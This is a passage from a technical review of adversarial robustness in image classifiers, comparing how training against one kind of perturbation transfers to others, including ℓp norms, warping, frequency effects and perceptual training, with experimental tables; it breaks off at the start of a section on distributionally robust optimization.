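Suppose two classifiers each take 100 input values and have a margin of 5 on some example. The first gives one value a weight of 10 and the rest a weight of 0, while the second gives every value a weight of 1. An ℓ∞ change of 0.1 can reduce the first classifier's margin by up to 0.1 × 10 = 1, so its answer is still correct. The same change can reduce the second's margin by up to 0.1 × 100 = 10, which leaves a margin of −5 and a wrong answer. An ℓ1 change of 1 reverses the results, because it can reduce the first classifier's margin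 by up to 10 but the second's by only 1. An ℓ2 change of 0.4 can reduce either margin by up to 4, because both lists of weights have a Euclidean length of 10.

Adversarial training minimizes the loss at the worst margin, so it acts as a penalty on the dual norm of the weights. Training on ℓ∞ changes penalizes the sum of the absolute weights, which favours relying on a few informative input values, whereas training on ℓ1 changes penalizes only the largest absolute weight, which favours spreading the decision over many values. According to *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, when some linear classifier separates the training data perfectly, the most robust one for a given norm separates the classes with the smallest weights, as measured by the dual norm.

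The penalties also overlap. If a classifier drops its weights on uninformative values, the sum of the weights' absolute values and their Euclidean length both fall, so training against ℓ∞ changes can bring some protection against ℓ2 changes. The largest weight may not fall, in which case protection against ℓ1 changes does not improve.

A deep network's scores often change almost linearly close to any one input, with the gradient in place of w. The argument therefore applies roughly to small perturbations of the input, and less well to large ones.

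### When robustness to one attack rules out robustness to another

The dual norms show that the two kinds of training push the weights in different directions, but they don't rule out a better classifier that is robust to both types of perturbation. Tramèr and Boneh proved that in one simple setting, no classifier of any kind can be robust to both.

In their setting, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and an input has one strong feature and d weak ones. The strong feature x0 equals the label with probability p0 and the opposite label otherwise. Each weak feature is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and mean η when the label is +1, or −η when it is −1. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, with η = 0.02 and p0 = 0.95. A single weak feature has the same sign as the label only about 50.8% of the time, but the sum of all the weak features has the correct sign 97.7%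 of the time, because its mean is 200 in the direction of the label and its standard deviation is 100.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.04 can shift every weak feature by twice η. Each shift is tiny compared with the feature's random variation, but together they total 400 and move the average of the sum from 200 to −200. The same attacker can barely move x0, which is always 1 or −1. An attacker with an ℓ1 limit of 2 can reverse x0, but can move the sum of the weak features by only 2.

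| Classifier | No attack | ℓ∞ change of 0.04 | ℓ1 change of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of x0 | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Sign of the sum of the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% |

Theorem 1 applies to every classifier, including those that combine the two kinds of feature in complicated ways. If the two attacks have an ℓ∞ limit of 2η and an ℓ1 limit of 2, the classifier's average error under them is at least one half, which is the error it would have if it always answered +1.

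Suppose the classifier receives an input whose strong feature points to +1 and whose weak features point to −1. It may be a +1 example whose weak features the ℓ∞ attacker has reversed, or a −1 example whose strong feature the ℓ1 attacker has reversed. Inputs made in these two ways follow the same distribution, so the classifier cannot distinguish them, and any answer that is correct for one is wrong for the other. Its accuracies under these two attacks therefore add up to 100%, and stronger attacks within the same limits can only lower them.

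Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar result for ℓ∞ changes and small rotations or translations. They place the features on a grid, like pixels, and let the attacker move x0 to one of N positions. Translations of up to 3 pixels in each direction give 49 positions. A classifier that relies on x0 can no longer locate it. If the classifier ignores all N positions instead, it must rely on the weak features and so fails under ℓ∞ changes. The average error is at least one half minus a term that shrinks as N grows. This result fits the sharp loss of accuracy on shifted digits that Engstrom and colleagues found after ℓ∞ training, although that loss could have other causes.

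Neither theorem shows that such conflicts are unavoidable in real images. The setting has only two sources of information, and each attack is just strong enough to reverse one of them. If the ℓ∞ limit were 0.01 instead of 0.04, the attack would lower the average of the sum from 200 to 100, and the sum's sign would still be correct about 84% of the time. A classifier that uses this sign would also keep its 97.6% accuracy under the ℓ1 attack, so it would be fairly robust to both. People can usually recognize a photograph after either kind of change, so photographs must contain information that survives both. Tramèr and Boneh caution that their distributions are much simpler than real data.

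### Training on several attacks at once

If the conflict were as strict in photographs, training on both attacks would fail completely. Tramèr and Boneh trained on both using CIFAR10, with an ℓ∞ limit of 4 levels out of 255 and an ℓ1 limit of 2,000 levels in total. For each image, their "avg" method used the perturbations from both attacks, while their "max" method used only the more harmful one. The last column of the table counts an image as correct only if the classifier withstood both attacks on it.

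| Training | Unmodified images | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ1 attack | Both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ only | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| ℓ1 only | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both, "avg" | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Both, "max" | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

The ℓ∞-trained model had 71.0% accuracy under the attack used in its training, but only 16.4% when the attacker could also choose an ℓ1 change. ℓ1 training transferred much better, raising accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack from zero to 53.4%. In the theoretical setting, such a gain would require an equal loss elsewhere.

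Training on both attacks worked, but with some loss of accuracy. The best model reached 61.1% in the last column. A model that matched the specialist on each attack could reach at most 66.2%, the lower of the two specialists' scores. Each figure comes from 1,000 test images, so a gap of five points is probably real, but differences of a point or two mean little.

Both jointly trained models classified all their training images correctly, even under attack. The networks were therefore flexible enough to resist both attacks on images they had seen, and they fell short only on new ones. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the models memorized more because they could not learn features robust to both attacks. If so, more training data might reduce the shortfall, though it could not in the setting of Theorem 1.

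Robustness to rotations and translations also failed to transfer to ℓ∞ changes. A model trained only on rotations and translations had about 83% accuracy against them but 0.0% against ℓ∞ changes. Training on both types gave 65.7%, out of a possible 71.0%, when the attacker chose the more harmful type for each image.

That model was still vulnerable to combinations of the two types. When Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker split the limit between them, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0%. The same kind of mixture lowered accuracy on MNIST from 83.8% to 62.6%. Mixing ℓ∞ with ℓ1 changes on CIFAR10 lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. This roughly matches their proofs about mixed attacks on linear classifiers.

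### Models that hide their weaknesses

On MNIST, training on several attacks failed for a further reason. Tramèr and Boneh found that the first layer of the digit classifier trained on ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3 had learned threshold filters. Such a filter outputs zero for any pixel value below a threshold of 0.3 or 0.7. Most pixels in MNIST are fully black (0) or fully white (1). An ℓ∞ attacker can raise a black pixel to 0.3 at most, so the filter's output stays at zero.

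This does protect against the training attack, but the protection depends on the exact size of the change. That dependence offers a simple explanation for why Mądry and colleagues' MNIST accuracy dropped sharply just past 0.3. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can concentrate the change on a few pixels and push them well over the threshold.

PGD usually can't find these changes. Below the threshold the filter's output is flat, so a small change to a black pixel doesn't affect it, and the gradient can't be used to tell which pixels to raise. This is gradient masking, where harmful changes exist but the gradients don't lead to them. Under an ℓ2 version of PGD, the ℓ∞-trained model appeared to keep 78.1% accuracy. A gradient-free attack that uses only the model's answers reduced it to 14.0%, and the worst result over all the ℓ2 attacks was 11.3%. An ordinary model kept 8.5%, so almost none of the robustness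 from ℓ∞ training transferred to ℓ2 attacks.

Gradient masking also weakened joint training. A model trained on ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 changes can resist the ℓ∞ attack with threshold filters, but these filters also mask the gradients that the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks use to generate its training examples. The "max" version kept 75.7% accuracy under ℓ2 PGD but only 56.0% when Tramèr and Boneh added other ℓ2 attacks. Its accuracy against all three types together was 52.4%. Models trained separately on each type scored 91.1%, 78.5% and 71.8% against that type, so a model without a trade-off could have reached 71.8% against all three.

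A model can even fail against the perturbation set it trained on. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one large gradient step in place of PGD's many small ones. Chan, Ong and Tan (2022), in *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers*, trained CIFAR10 models on FGSM with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. The models averaged 85.1% accuracy under FGSM, slightly more than the 84.8% they scored on unmodified images, but only 0.01% under PGD with the same limit. Models trained on PGD scored 54.0% under FGSM and 49.6% under PGD. Training on FGSM had made the single-step attack ineffective, but almost every image still had a perturbation within the limit that caused a misclassification.

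Training on random noise can fail in a similar way. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, trained a model on images with Gaussian noise, which adds a random number from a bell curve to every pixel value. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model's loss was lowest on noise of nearly that strength and higher on weaker noise, which should be easier. In an image with thousands of values, random noise of a given strength nearly always has about the same total length, so the model hardly ever trains on smaller noise. Using unmodified images for half of the training largely fixed this. Adversarial training avoids the problem because it looks for the worst case among all allowed changes, including small ones.

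### Fine detail and broad patterns

Fog, blur and contrast changes usually exceed any ℓp limit used in training, so norms explain little about these cases. The best-known explanation for them concerns the scale of the patterns in an image. A Fourier transform splits an image into waves of light and dark. Low-frequency waves form broad, smooth areas, and high-frequency waves form fine detail.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, propose that training on noise or on adversarial changes makes a model rely less on fine detail and more on broad patterns. Random noise alters far more of the fine detail than of the broad patterns, and many kinds of blur remove fine detail, so this shift should help against both. Fog and reduced contrast mostly alter broad patterns, so it should make the model more vulnerable to them. Their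 CIFAR10 results, averaged over five levels of severity, mostly fit:

| Test images | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% |
| Shot noise (grain, as in dim light) | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 80.2% |
| Motion blur | 80.8% | 77.2% | 80.5% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% |

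The benefit for blur depends on the type of blur. With adversarial training, accuracy fell by about 5 points on images with altered contrast and by 9 points on unmodified images, so contrast is a weaker example than it looks. Fog is a clearer one, because the ordinary model kept 93% of its unmodified accuracy in fog, while the adversarially trained model kept 83%.

Yin and colleagues tested this more directly with perturbations built from chosen frequencies. When they added noise made only of the lowest frequencies, the ordinary model made less than half as many errors as the two trained models. With high-frequency noise, the trained models did far better. Yin and colleagues also trained a model behind a filter that removed fine detail, without noise or attacks. Its accuracy rose on glass blur and shot noise and fell on fog and contrast, as expected under this account.

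Another of their experiments is evidence against this account. They trained a model on random noise with the same average strength at each frequency as fog. The account suggests that this should help in fog, but accuracy fell at every severity, from 96.1% to 90.9% in the lightest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% in the heaviest. The model did become more robust to individual low-frequency waves. Fog evidently differs from this noise in some other important way, perhaps in how its waves line up to form a smooth haze. Yin and colleagues suggest instead that because natural images carry most of their content in low frequencies, a model can't learn to ignore them as easily as it ignores fine detail.

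#### Later tests

The losses on fog and contrast have held up well. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports them for ImageNet models with ℓ∞ training. Kireev and colleagues trained CIFAR10 models with a range of ℓ2 limits, including very small ones:

| ℓ2 training limit | Gaussian noise | Fog | Contrast | Average of 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
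| None (ordinary) | 47.1% | 88.5% | 76.4% | 74.6% |
| 0.01 | 59.6% | 86.7% | 72.3% | 78.2% |
| 0.1 | 83.4% | 77.5% | 63.5% | 83.4% |
| 0.5 | 83.8% | 61.5% | 50.5% | 79.4% |
| 1 | 78.4% | 54.1% | 44.0% | 73.7% |

At a limit of 0.1, accuracy was only 1.5 points below ordinary training on unmodified images but 11 points below in fog, so a general loss of accuracy can't explain the difference. The last column may also explain why researchers disagreed about whether adversarial training helps with everyday corruptions. On average, it helps at small limits but not at larger ones.

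Chan and colleagues directly changed which frequencies models rely on. They computed a map of how strongly each pixel affected the loss, and added a training term that pushed this map towards either broad patterns or fine detail. For FGSM-trained models, accuracy under Gaussian noise was 62.9% with a push towards fine detail, 69.4% with no push and 76.6% with a push towards broad patterns. In fog the order reversed, at 67.2%, 63.0% and 56.6%. Repeated runs without the push varied by four or five points, so the differences between neighbouring settings are uncertain, but the trends run in opposite directions, as the account predicts.

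The push towards broad patterns also raised accuracy under PGD from 0.01% to 46.3%, which means it removed the FGSM shortcut. Removing the shortcut may explain some of the change in noise and fog accuracy. When Chan and colleagues applied the push to ordinary training, which has no such shortcut, accuracy rose by about 6 points under Gaussian noise, fell by less than 2 points under contrast changes and hardly changed in fog. Accuracy under PGD remained at zero, so relying on broad patterns does not by itself protect against adversarial attacks.

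Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, reached a similar conclusion with networks trained to imitate activity in the human visual cortex. The more robust networks relied more on low frequencies and on a middle band, and the correlation between robustness and reliance on the middle band was 0.98. They then trained other networks to rely on each band by scrambling the remaining frequencies in 30% or 50% of the training images. Relying on the middle band made these networks less robust, while relying on low frequencies helped only slightly, even though it changed their frequency use much more than the brain data had. The frequency shift in the brain-trained networks therefore looks mostly like a by-product of whatever made them robust.

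Studies of more models also show limits to the frequency explanation. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared 48 ResNet-50 models trained in different ways. Good performance on low-frequency content correlated with adversarial robustness, but across all 48 models it had no meaningful correlation with accuracy on corrupted images. The harmful frequencies also depend on the architecture. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, removed fine detail from attacked images in stages. They found that middle and high frequencies caused most of the damage in convolutional networks, while low and middle frequencies did in vision transformers.

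The frequency account is therefore a good guide to the trade-off between protection against noise and protection against fog and contrast changes, mainly in convolutional networks. It does not reliably predict which protection will transfer in general.

### Three causes of narrow transfer

The simplest cause is that the training objective does not count errors outside the perturbation set. A developer can test for this by adding the new perturbation to training and measuring how much this closes the gap with a model trained only on that perturbation. On CIFAR10, Tramèr and Boneh's ℓ∞-trained model scored 16.4% under the ℓ1 attack, while their ℓ1-trained model scored 66.2%. Training on both attacks gave 62.5%, which closes more than nine tenths of the gap, so most of the failure to transfer in this case came from the lack of training on ℓ1 changes.

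When features really conflict, accuracy suffers even after training on both perturbations. In the same experiment, joint training lowered accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack from 71.0% to 65.7%. A larger dataset or a better training method might recover some of that loss, so it may overstate the conflict. Noise and fog also look less opposed than the frequency account suggests. Yin and colleagues tested a version of AutoAugment, which trains on a varied mixture of image changes, with the brightness and contrast changes removed. Compared with ordinary training, it raised accuracy from 67.7% to 78.3% under shot noise and from 90.0% to 94.6% in fog. A single model can therefore improve on both, although training on Gaussian noise alone gave much higher accuracy under shot noise.

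The remaining cause is that a model can learn a shortcut that works only against the training attack, so a different attack can succeed within the same perturbation set. FGSM training is the clearest example, because PGD breaks the model with perturbations from the same set. Tramèr and Boneh found another example when training against ℓ1 perturbations. Their attack changed a fixed fraction of the pixel values at each step, and the model learned to resist changes of that form without becoming robust to ℓ1 perturbations in general. Choosing the fraction at random for each attack solved the problem. Widening the perturbation set would not reliably fix such a shortcut, since the model could also learn one against the training attack on the wider set.

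## Which training methods widen the protection?

Researchers have widened the protection by training on a broader set of perturbations and by penalizing how much a model's outputs change when its inputs change. Both approaches usually reduce accuracy somewhat on unmodified images, and many attacks still succeed with either.

### Training on changes that look small

People barely notice faint noise, slight warping or a small shift in colour, though these alter the pixels in very different ways. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, trained against all such changes at once by limiting how different the image looks. No formula captures human perception exactly, so they used LPIPS, which compares a neural network's responses to two images:

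1. Run each image through a convolutional network and record the activations, which are the numbers each layer produces. They form a grid with a list of numbers at each position.
2. Rescale the list at each position to a Euclidean length of 1.
3. Divide each layer's values by the square root of its number of grid positions, so that layers with large grids do not dominate.
4. Join the values from all layers into one long list, φ(x).

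The LPIPS distance is the Euclidean distance between the two lists:

```
d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂
```

To check this measure against human judgement, Laidlaw and colleagues showed online workers pairs of images for one second each and asked whether the two were the same. The share of pairs that workers called different correlated at 0.94 with the LPIPS distance computed from AlexNet, an early image network.

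Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) keeps the usual objective of adversarial training, but its perturbation set contains every image within an LPIPS distance ε of the original. This set has no simple shape, so an attack cannot just clip each pixel value back into range as PGD does. The main attack instead looks for an image x′ that maximizes:

```
loss(x′, y) − λ × max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)
```

The second term is zero inside the limit and grows outside it, at a rate set by λ. For testing, the researchers adjust λ until the attack finds a harmful image within the limit. They skip this adjustment during training to save time, so some training images may fall outside the limit. One version of PAT measures distance with a fixed AlexNet, and the other uses the classifier's own activations, so its distance measure changes as the classifier learns.

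The table shows results for ResNet-50 models on 100 ImageNet classes. The last column counts an image only if the model withstood all five attacks on it.

| Training | Unmodified images | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | JPEG | StAdv | ReColor | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% |
| ℓ2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% |
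| PAT, AlexNet distance | 75.7% | 46.8% | 41.0% | 55.9% | 39.0% | 40.8% | 25.5% |
| PAT, own distance | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% |

PAT reached 32.5% accuracy against the five attacks together without training on any of them, compared with 12.3% for ℓ2 training and 0.5% for ℓ∞ training. The gain comes from better accuracy against warping (StAdv) and recolouring (ReColor). The AlexNet version of PAT is 16 points better than the ℓ2 model against StAdv and 10 points better against ReColor, but the two are within a point of each other on unmodified images and on the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and JPEG attacks.

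The better PAT model averages 46.4% over the five attacks, and the ℓ2 model averages 39.5%. Laidlaw and colleagues report a larger gap on unseen attacks, 46.4% to 31.5%, but they appear to have divided the ℓ2 model's total on its four unseen attacks by five instead of four.

### Is the perceptual set simply larger?

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) object in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* that PAT may do well because its perturbation set already covers most of the test attacks. They call an attack unforeseen only if its perturbation set contains the whole training perturbation set and more. In the PAT experiments, the LPIPS attack was the strongest tested and its perturbation set contained a large portion of the others, so the tests were closer to the reverse case.

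Laidlaw and colleagues largely agree about the overlap. They describe ℓp and spatial changes as almost entirely within the set of changes people can't see. The LPIPS attack also succeeded on nearly every image that an ℓ2 or StAdv attack could get misclassified. This is indirect evidence, because two attacks can succeed on the same photograph by making completely different changes. Their distance measurements are more direct evidence. The five attacks produced images at similar LPIPS distances from the originals, while the ℓp distances varied widely. An ℓ2 limit large enough to cover all five would be too large for useful training, but a moderate LPIPS limit can cover them.

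Results at different limits also support the objection. On CIFAR10, the AlexNet version of PAT had 64.5% accuracy under StAdv with a training limit of 1, but only 5.8% with a limit of 0.5, below the 7.8% from ℓ2 training. Accuracy against four attacks together (ℓ∞, ℓ2, StAdv and ReColor) fell from 27.8% to 2.1% at the smaller limit. Much of PAT's protection against warping therefore depends on training with a perturbation set large enough to include it. Accuracy on unmodified images was lower at the larger limit, at 71.6% compared with 86.6%.

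Even so, PAT doesn't require the developer to list the attacks in advance. Training on all four CIFAR10 attacks, using the most harmful one for each image, gave 21.4% accuracy against the four together and 84.0% on unmodified images. PAT with its own distance measure gave 21.9% and 82.4%, in about a quarter of the training time.

Visible patches, such as a bright sticker on a photograph of a dog, lie outside the perceptual set because they are easy to see, even though the photograph still shows a dog. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test patches, so their results are not evidence that PAT protects against them. But they found that PAT models lost less accuracy than other adversarially trained models under random corruptions, including plainly visible fog and blur. This suggests some benefit beyond the perturbations used in training, though random corruptions are a much easier test than attacks.

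PAT also doesn't make models robust to the LPIPS-bounded perturbations it trains on. On CIFAR10, the strongest LPIPS attack reduced the AlexNet version's accuracy to 9.8% with only half the perturbation limit used in training.

### Penalizing sensitivity to change

Dai and colleagues took a different approach, which leaves the perturbation set as it is and adds a penalty to the training. They treat a model as a feature extractor h followed by a final classifier, and define the variation of h over a perturbation set N as:

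```
V(h, N) = E[ max over x₁, x₂ in N(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ]
```

An image's variation is the largest distance between the features of any two allowed versions of it. Variation regularization averages this over the training set, multiplies it by a weight λ, and adds it to the usual adversarial loss. In the main experiments, the feature extractor h is the whole network, so the penalty applies to the scores the network gives each class.

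The theory concerns a larger set T that contains S. It bounds how much the average worst-case loss can rise when the attacker moves from S to T:

```
loss over T − loss over S  ≤  ρ × σ × V(h, T)
```

Here σ limits how fast the final classifier's output can change with the features, and ρ limits how fast the loss can change with that output. The worst image in T and the worst image in S are both allowed versions of the same original, so on average their features differ by at most V(h, T). If ρ and σ are both 1 and V(h, T) is 0.3, the loss can rise by at most 0.3.

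A developer can't measure V(h, T) without knowing T. Dai and colleagues therefore assume an expansion function, which uses the variation over S to set an upper limit on the variation over T. This limit shrinks to zero as the variation over S does. If such a function exists, reducing sensitivity to known perturbations also limits sensitivity to unseen ones. If a network could be almost steady under small pixel changes and still react strongly to rotation, no such function would exist for rotation.

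Dai and colleagues prove that the function exists for certain linear feature extractors when both sets use ℓp limits. For neural networks, they have only measurements. Across 315 ResNet-18 checkpoints for each training norm, variation over larger ℓ∞ and ℓ2 sets stayed below a straight line with a fairly small slope. This supports the assumption for those norms but not for warping, where the method brought its largest gain. They also caution that the bound can be loose.

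The table gives some of the ResNet-18 results. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and ImageNette contains ten ImageNet classes. The last column combines the training attack with larger ℓ∞ and ℓ2 changes, StAdv, and ReColor.

| Dataset and training | Penalty | Unmodified images | Training attack | Training attack and StAdv | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, ℓ2 | No | 88.5% | 66.7% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
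| CIFAR10, ℓ2 | Yes | 85.2% | 67.4% | 34.4% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR10, ℓ∞ | No | 82.8% | 47.5% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| CIFAR10, ℓ∞ | Yes | 72.9% | 48.8% | 18.6% | 12.6% |
| ImageNette, ℓ∞ | No | 80.6% | 49.6% | 34.3% | 25.7% |
| ImageNette, ℓ∞ | Yes | 78.0% | 50.8% | 42.4% | 31.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | No | 54.9% | 22.7% | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | Yes | 49.0% | 25.0% | 5.0% | 3.5% |

The penalty improved protection against the combined attacks on every dataset, though only very slightly on CIFAR-100. It usually preserved protection against the training attack, but for an ℓ2-trained model on ImageNette, accuracy under that attack fell from 85.0% to 83.1%. Accuracy on unmodified images always fell, which is unsurprising because a model that gives every image the same scores has no variation to penalize.

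#### A simpler penalty

*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* uses a similar penalty on the distance between the model's outputs for the original image and for the worst perturbed version. Its bound doesn't require the unseen set of perturbations to contain the set used in training, but it depends on how far the unseen attack can move the outputs, which a developer still can't measure in advance.

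These results are the strongest evidence that training on one perturbation type can protect against others. A CIFAR10 model with standard ℓ2 training withstood all four attacks tested (ℓ2, ℓ∞, StAdv and ReColor) on 1.2% of test images. Adding the penalty raised this to 31.3%, while accuracy on unmodified images fell from 91.2% to 89.4%. A model trained on the most harmful of the four attacks for each image reached 37.4%. The penalty therefore closed more than four fifths of the gap between standard ℓ2 training and training on all four attacks, without using the other three, but it doubled the training time.

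The gain was much smaller on a wider test with twelve attacks, including the eight from ImageNet-UA. Without a penalty, ℓ2 training gave 0.1% accuracy against all twelve together and ℓ∞ training gave 1.3%. The penalty raised these figures to 5.9% and 5.5%. Penalizing the model's reaction to random noise instead gave 6.2% and 8.4%, but it lowered accuracy under the ℓ∞ training attack from 51.0% to 40.6%.

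The researchers used only the known attacks to choose which stage of training to report. However, the strength of the penalty also matters a great deal. Accuracy under StAdv was 17% with a strength of 0.5 in the wider test and 48% with a strength of 1 in the smaller one. Using StAdv accuracy to choose the strength would mean tuning on an unseen attack, and a developer who did not know about StAdv could not do this.

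### Training on everyday distortions

Gulshad and Smeulders (2021), in *Natural Perturbed Training for General Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, trained networks on random distortions without searching for the worst case. They used elastic and wave-like warping, blur, reduced colour saturation, Gaussian noise and dots that hid part of the image. To make the comparison fair, they set the strength of each distortion, and of an ℓ∞ attack, so that each lowered an ordinary network's accuracy by about 10 points.

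Across six datasets, training on elastic warping or hidden areas reduced the losses from most other distortions. The main exception was Gaussian noise, where elastic training did not help on three datasets. Adversarial training did worse, nearly doubling the losses from elastic warping and hidden areas on a dataset of bird species and another with many similar classes. It helped more on two datasets with ten broad classes.

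In another test, Gulshad and Smeulders trained a CIFAR10 network on four of the distortions, leaving out waves and blur. Waves lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 10.2 points, and blur lowered it by 10.5. The trained network scored 5.1 points below the ordinary network's accuracy on unmodified images when tested on waves, and 3.6 points below it when tested on blur. The training therefore removed about half of the loss from waves and two thirds of the loss from blur. Some of this came from a general improvement, since the trained network was also 1.6 points more accurate on unmodified images.

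All these forms of training also helped against the ℓ∞ attack, but that attack was very mild. It lowered an ordinary network's accuracy by only 10 points, whereas the attacks in most studies of adversarial training reduce it to almost zero. The result is therefore not evidence that random distortions can replace adversarial training.

Other studies conflict with some of these findings. Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders (2020), in *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness*, found that Gaussian noise gave the least protection against unseen distortions, while Rusak and colleagues reported that carefully tuned noise transferred well. Laugros and colleagues found that training on distortions did not help against adversarial attacks. Differences in perturbation strength may explain some of the disagreement, since neither group matched the perturbations by their effect on accuracy.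 Strength may also explain why Kang and colleagues found that elastic training did harm, because they trained on the worst warping an attacker could find, often at large sizes.

Training on one distortion doesn't always protect against another that looks similar. In the 2020 experiments on CIFAR10, training on elastic distortions did not help with wave distortions, although both bend the image.

### Recent claims about unforeseen attacks

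Several defences from 2025 and 2026 are described as robust to unseen attacks, but the tests often use a new way of searching for familiar perturbations, or no attacker.

In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) train separate copies of a network on unmodified images, ℓ∞ changes and ℓ2 changes, and repeatedly average the copies' weights. The full method therefore trains on both norms, and the researchers chose how much each copy counts in the average partly by the method's accuracy under the ℓ2 attack. Their "union" score is the average of the two robust accuracies, not the share of images the network classifies correctly under both attacks.

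The perturbations described as unseen are random corruptions. On heavily corrupted CIFAR10 images, the full method raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 75.2% to 77.8%. But accuracy on unmodified images rose more, from 84.3% to 88.0%, so corruption lowered the new model's accuracy slightly more than the old one's. A version without ℓ2 training is a better test of transfer. Its accuracy under the ℓ2 attack was 58.1%, compared with 57.0% for standard ℓ∞ training, and the gain on a larger network was 5 points.

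*Leveraging Generalizability of Image-to-Image Translation for Enhanced Adversarial Defense* (2025) restores attacked images before classifying them. Of its seven test attacks, only DeepFool was absent from training. Like the other six, it uses small pixel changes, so success against it is weak evidence of protection against other perturbation types.

*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) presents a detector that flags attacked images without classifying them. The detector, trained on two attacks, was right 93.5% to 97.5% of the time on four others. At least one of the four, CW, is another search for small pixel changes. An existing detector did nearly as well on some attacks and slightly better on one (94.5% against 93.5%), so the new method adds less than its high scores suggest.

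*AMRM-Pure* tests other norms. Its best version kept 70.2% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks on photographs of house numbers, compared with 63.3% for DiffPure, but another version did slightly worse than DiffPure on CIFAR-100. These are purification defences, so a stronger attack might lower the scores.

*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reviews training on several attacks, new training objectives, larger models and ensembles, and describes the gains from all of them as limited. The results for new attack types mostly agree with this. The penalty on output changes is a partial exception, because it brought a large gain on four attacks and a small one on twelve.

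### What the successful methods share

The methods with the clearest gains either train on a broader set of perturbations or make the model less sensitive to change in general. Large-scale pretraining could also help by giving the model better features, since a model trained on many kinds of images may rely less on details that one attack can alter. DINOv2's high score on ImageNet-UA fits this idea, but the evidence on small pixel changes does not. In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, none of the seven models that learned without labels kept more than 0.2% accuracy under the CW attack.

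Adding adversarial training to a pretrained model can narrow its protection again. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) tested versions of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, that had been adversarially trained on ℓ∞ perturbations. These versions resisted ℓ∞ perturbations but remained vulnerable to ℓ2 perturbations and visible patches. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves, for a simple family of classification tasks, that adversarial pretraining can give the best possible robustness on new tasks, while ordinary pretraining cannot, even with unlimited data. The proof does not address whether this protection extends to new types of perturbation.

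Training on a broader set of perturbations and penalizing sensitivity can work together. When Dai and colleagues added their variation penalty to PAT at the smaller limit of 0.5, accuracy rose from 5.8% to 44.9% under StAdv and from 2.1% to 24.9% against the four CIFAR10 attacks together. Doubling the limit instead had raised accuracy against the four attacks to 27.8%, but lowered accuracy on unmodified images by 15 points. The penalty lowered accuracy on unmodified images by only 1.5 points, although it also reduced accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack from 38.8% to 31.4%.

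## Does distributionally robust optimization protect outside its uncertainty set?

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) guarantees nothing outside its uncertainty set unless the developer assumes that the loss changes gradually as the data change. Inside the set, it can greatly improve worst-case performance. On data from new places, hospitals or populations, it has usually done no better than ordinary training (ERM). However, researchers have reported larger gains for a recent method that builds its set differently.

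### What three common sets leave out

Group DRO relies on groups that the developer has labelled in the training data, such as waterbirds photographed on land. Its uncertainty set contains every mixture of these groups. If P₁ to Pₘ are the groups' distributions and q₁ to qₘ are their shares, each distribution in the set has the form:

```
Q  =  q₁P₁ + q₂P₂ + ... + qₘPₘ      (the shares are at least 0 and add up to 1)
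```

The loss on a mixture of groups is the average of their losses, weighted by their shares. If two groups have losses of 0.10 and 0.30, an equal mixture has a loss of 0.20, and no mixture has a loss above 0.30. Because the worst distribution is always a single group, training only has to reduce the highest group loss. The 0.30 limit does not cover a third group that is not a mixture of the first two. If that group has a loss of 2 and makes up 10% of the data after deployment, the total loss can reach 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.47.

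A divergence ball needs no group labels. It contains every distribution Q that is close to the training distribution P by a measure such as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

```
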